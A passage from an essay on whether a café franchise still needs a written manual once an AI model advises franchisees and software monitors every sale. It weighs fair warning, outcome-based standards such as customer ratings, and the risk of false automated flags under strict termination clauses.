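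A clause stating that the manual always prevails would settle who was in breach. It would also make the assistant useless wherever the manual was strict and the best cafés had found a better method. The founder could instead have the software flag any advice that conflicts with the manual, and she could then decide whether to change the rule or enforce it even against her best cafés. She could also make fewer of the manual's instructions mandatory, which would leave the assistant more room to advise.

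### Checking conduct without a written rule

If tills and cameras record everything, the founder might not need a written rule. Software could compare each café with the best ones and show her which had departed from good practice. McDonald's already uses a platform in Britain for what it calls an "always-on" assessment of its restaurants. Continuous records can also be better evidence than a report from an inspector who stayed for an hour.

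Software still has to compare conduct with some standard. If the only standard is a model's score, the stranger can't know before he sells the bread whether the sale will count against him. Afterwards he could argue that the camera mistook fresh loaves for old ones, but he would have trouble arguing that the standard didn't apply to him or that the founder had no right to impose it.

A franchisee could get fair warning without a manual by asking the model beforehand, if the founder promised to be bound by its answer. But she would have to keep the answers, and other franchisees would expect the same treatment, so she would soon have a written collection of rulings, which is a kind of manual.

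For certain steps, American drug rules normally require one person to do the work and another to check it. Automated equipment can replace one of them, as long as a person checks that it worked properly. The factory still needs the written procedure.

A written standard can be much shorter than a description of the work. McDonald's required its franchisees to run restaurants in a "good, clean, wholesome manner," and Holiday Inn's hotels had to meet minimum quality scores. The founder could require an average customer rating of 4.5 and let an AI teach each café how to reach it. She would need to write down the rating, how she measures it and what happens to a café that falls below it. The stranger could then read the terms before signing and dispute the measurement later.

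Rules written for occasional inspections can also become much harsher when software checks every sale. Jackson Hewitt's contract allowed immediate termination after three failures in a year, even if the franchisee had corrected them. Suppose a café under the same rule makes 500 sales a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. The owner would have three false failures on record in about six days, and to contest them he would need to know which rule he had supposedly broken each time.
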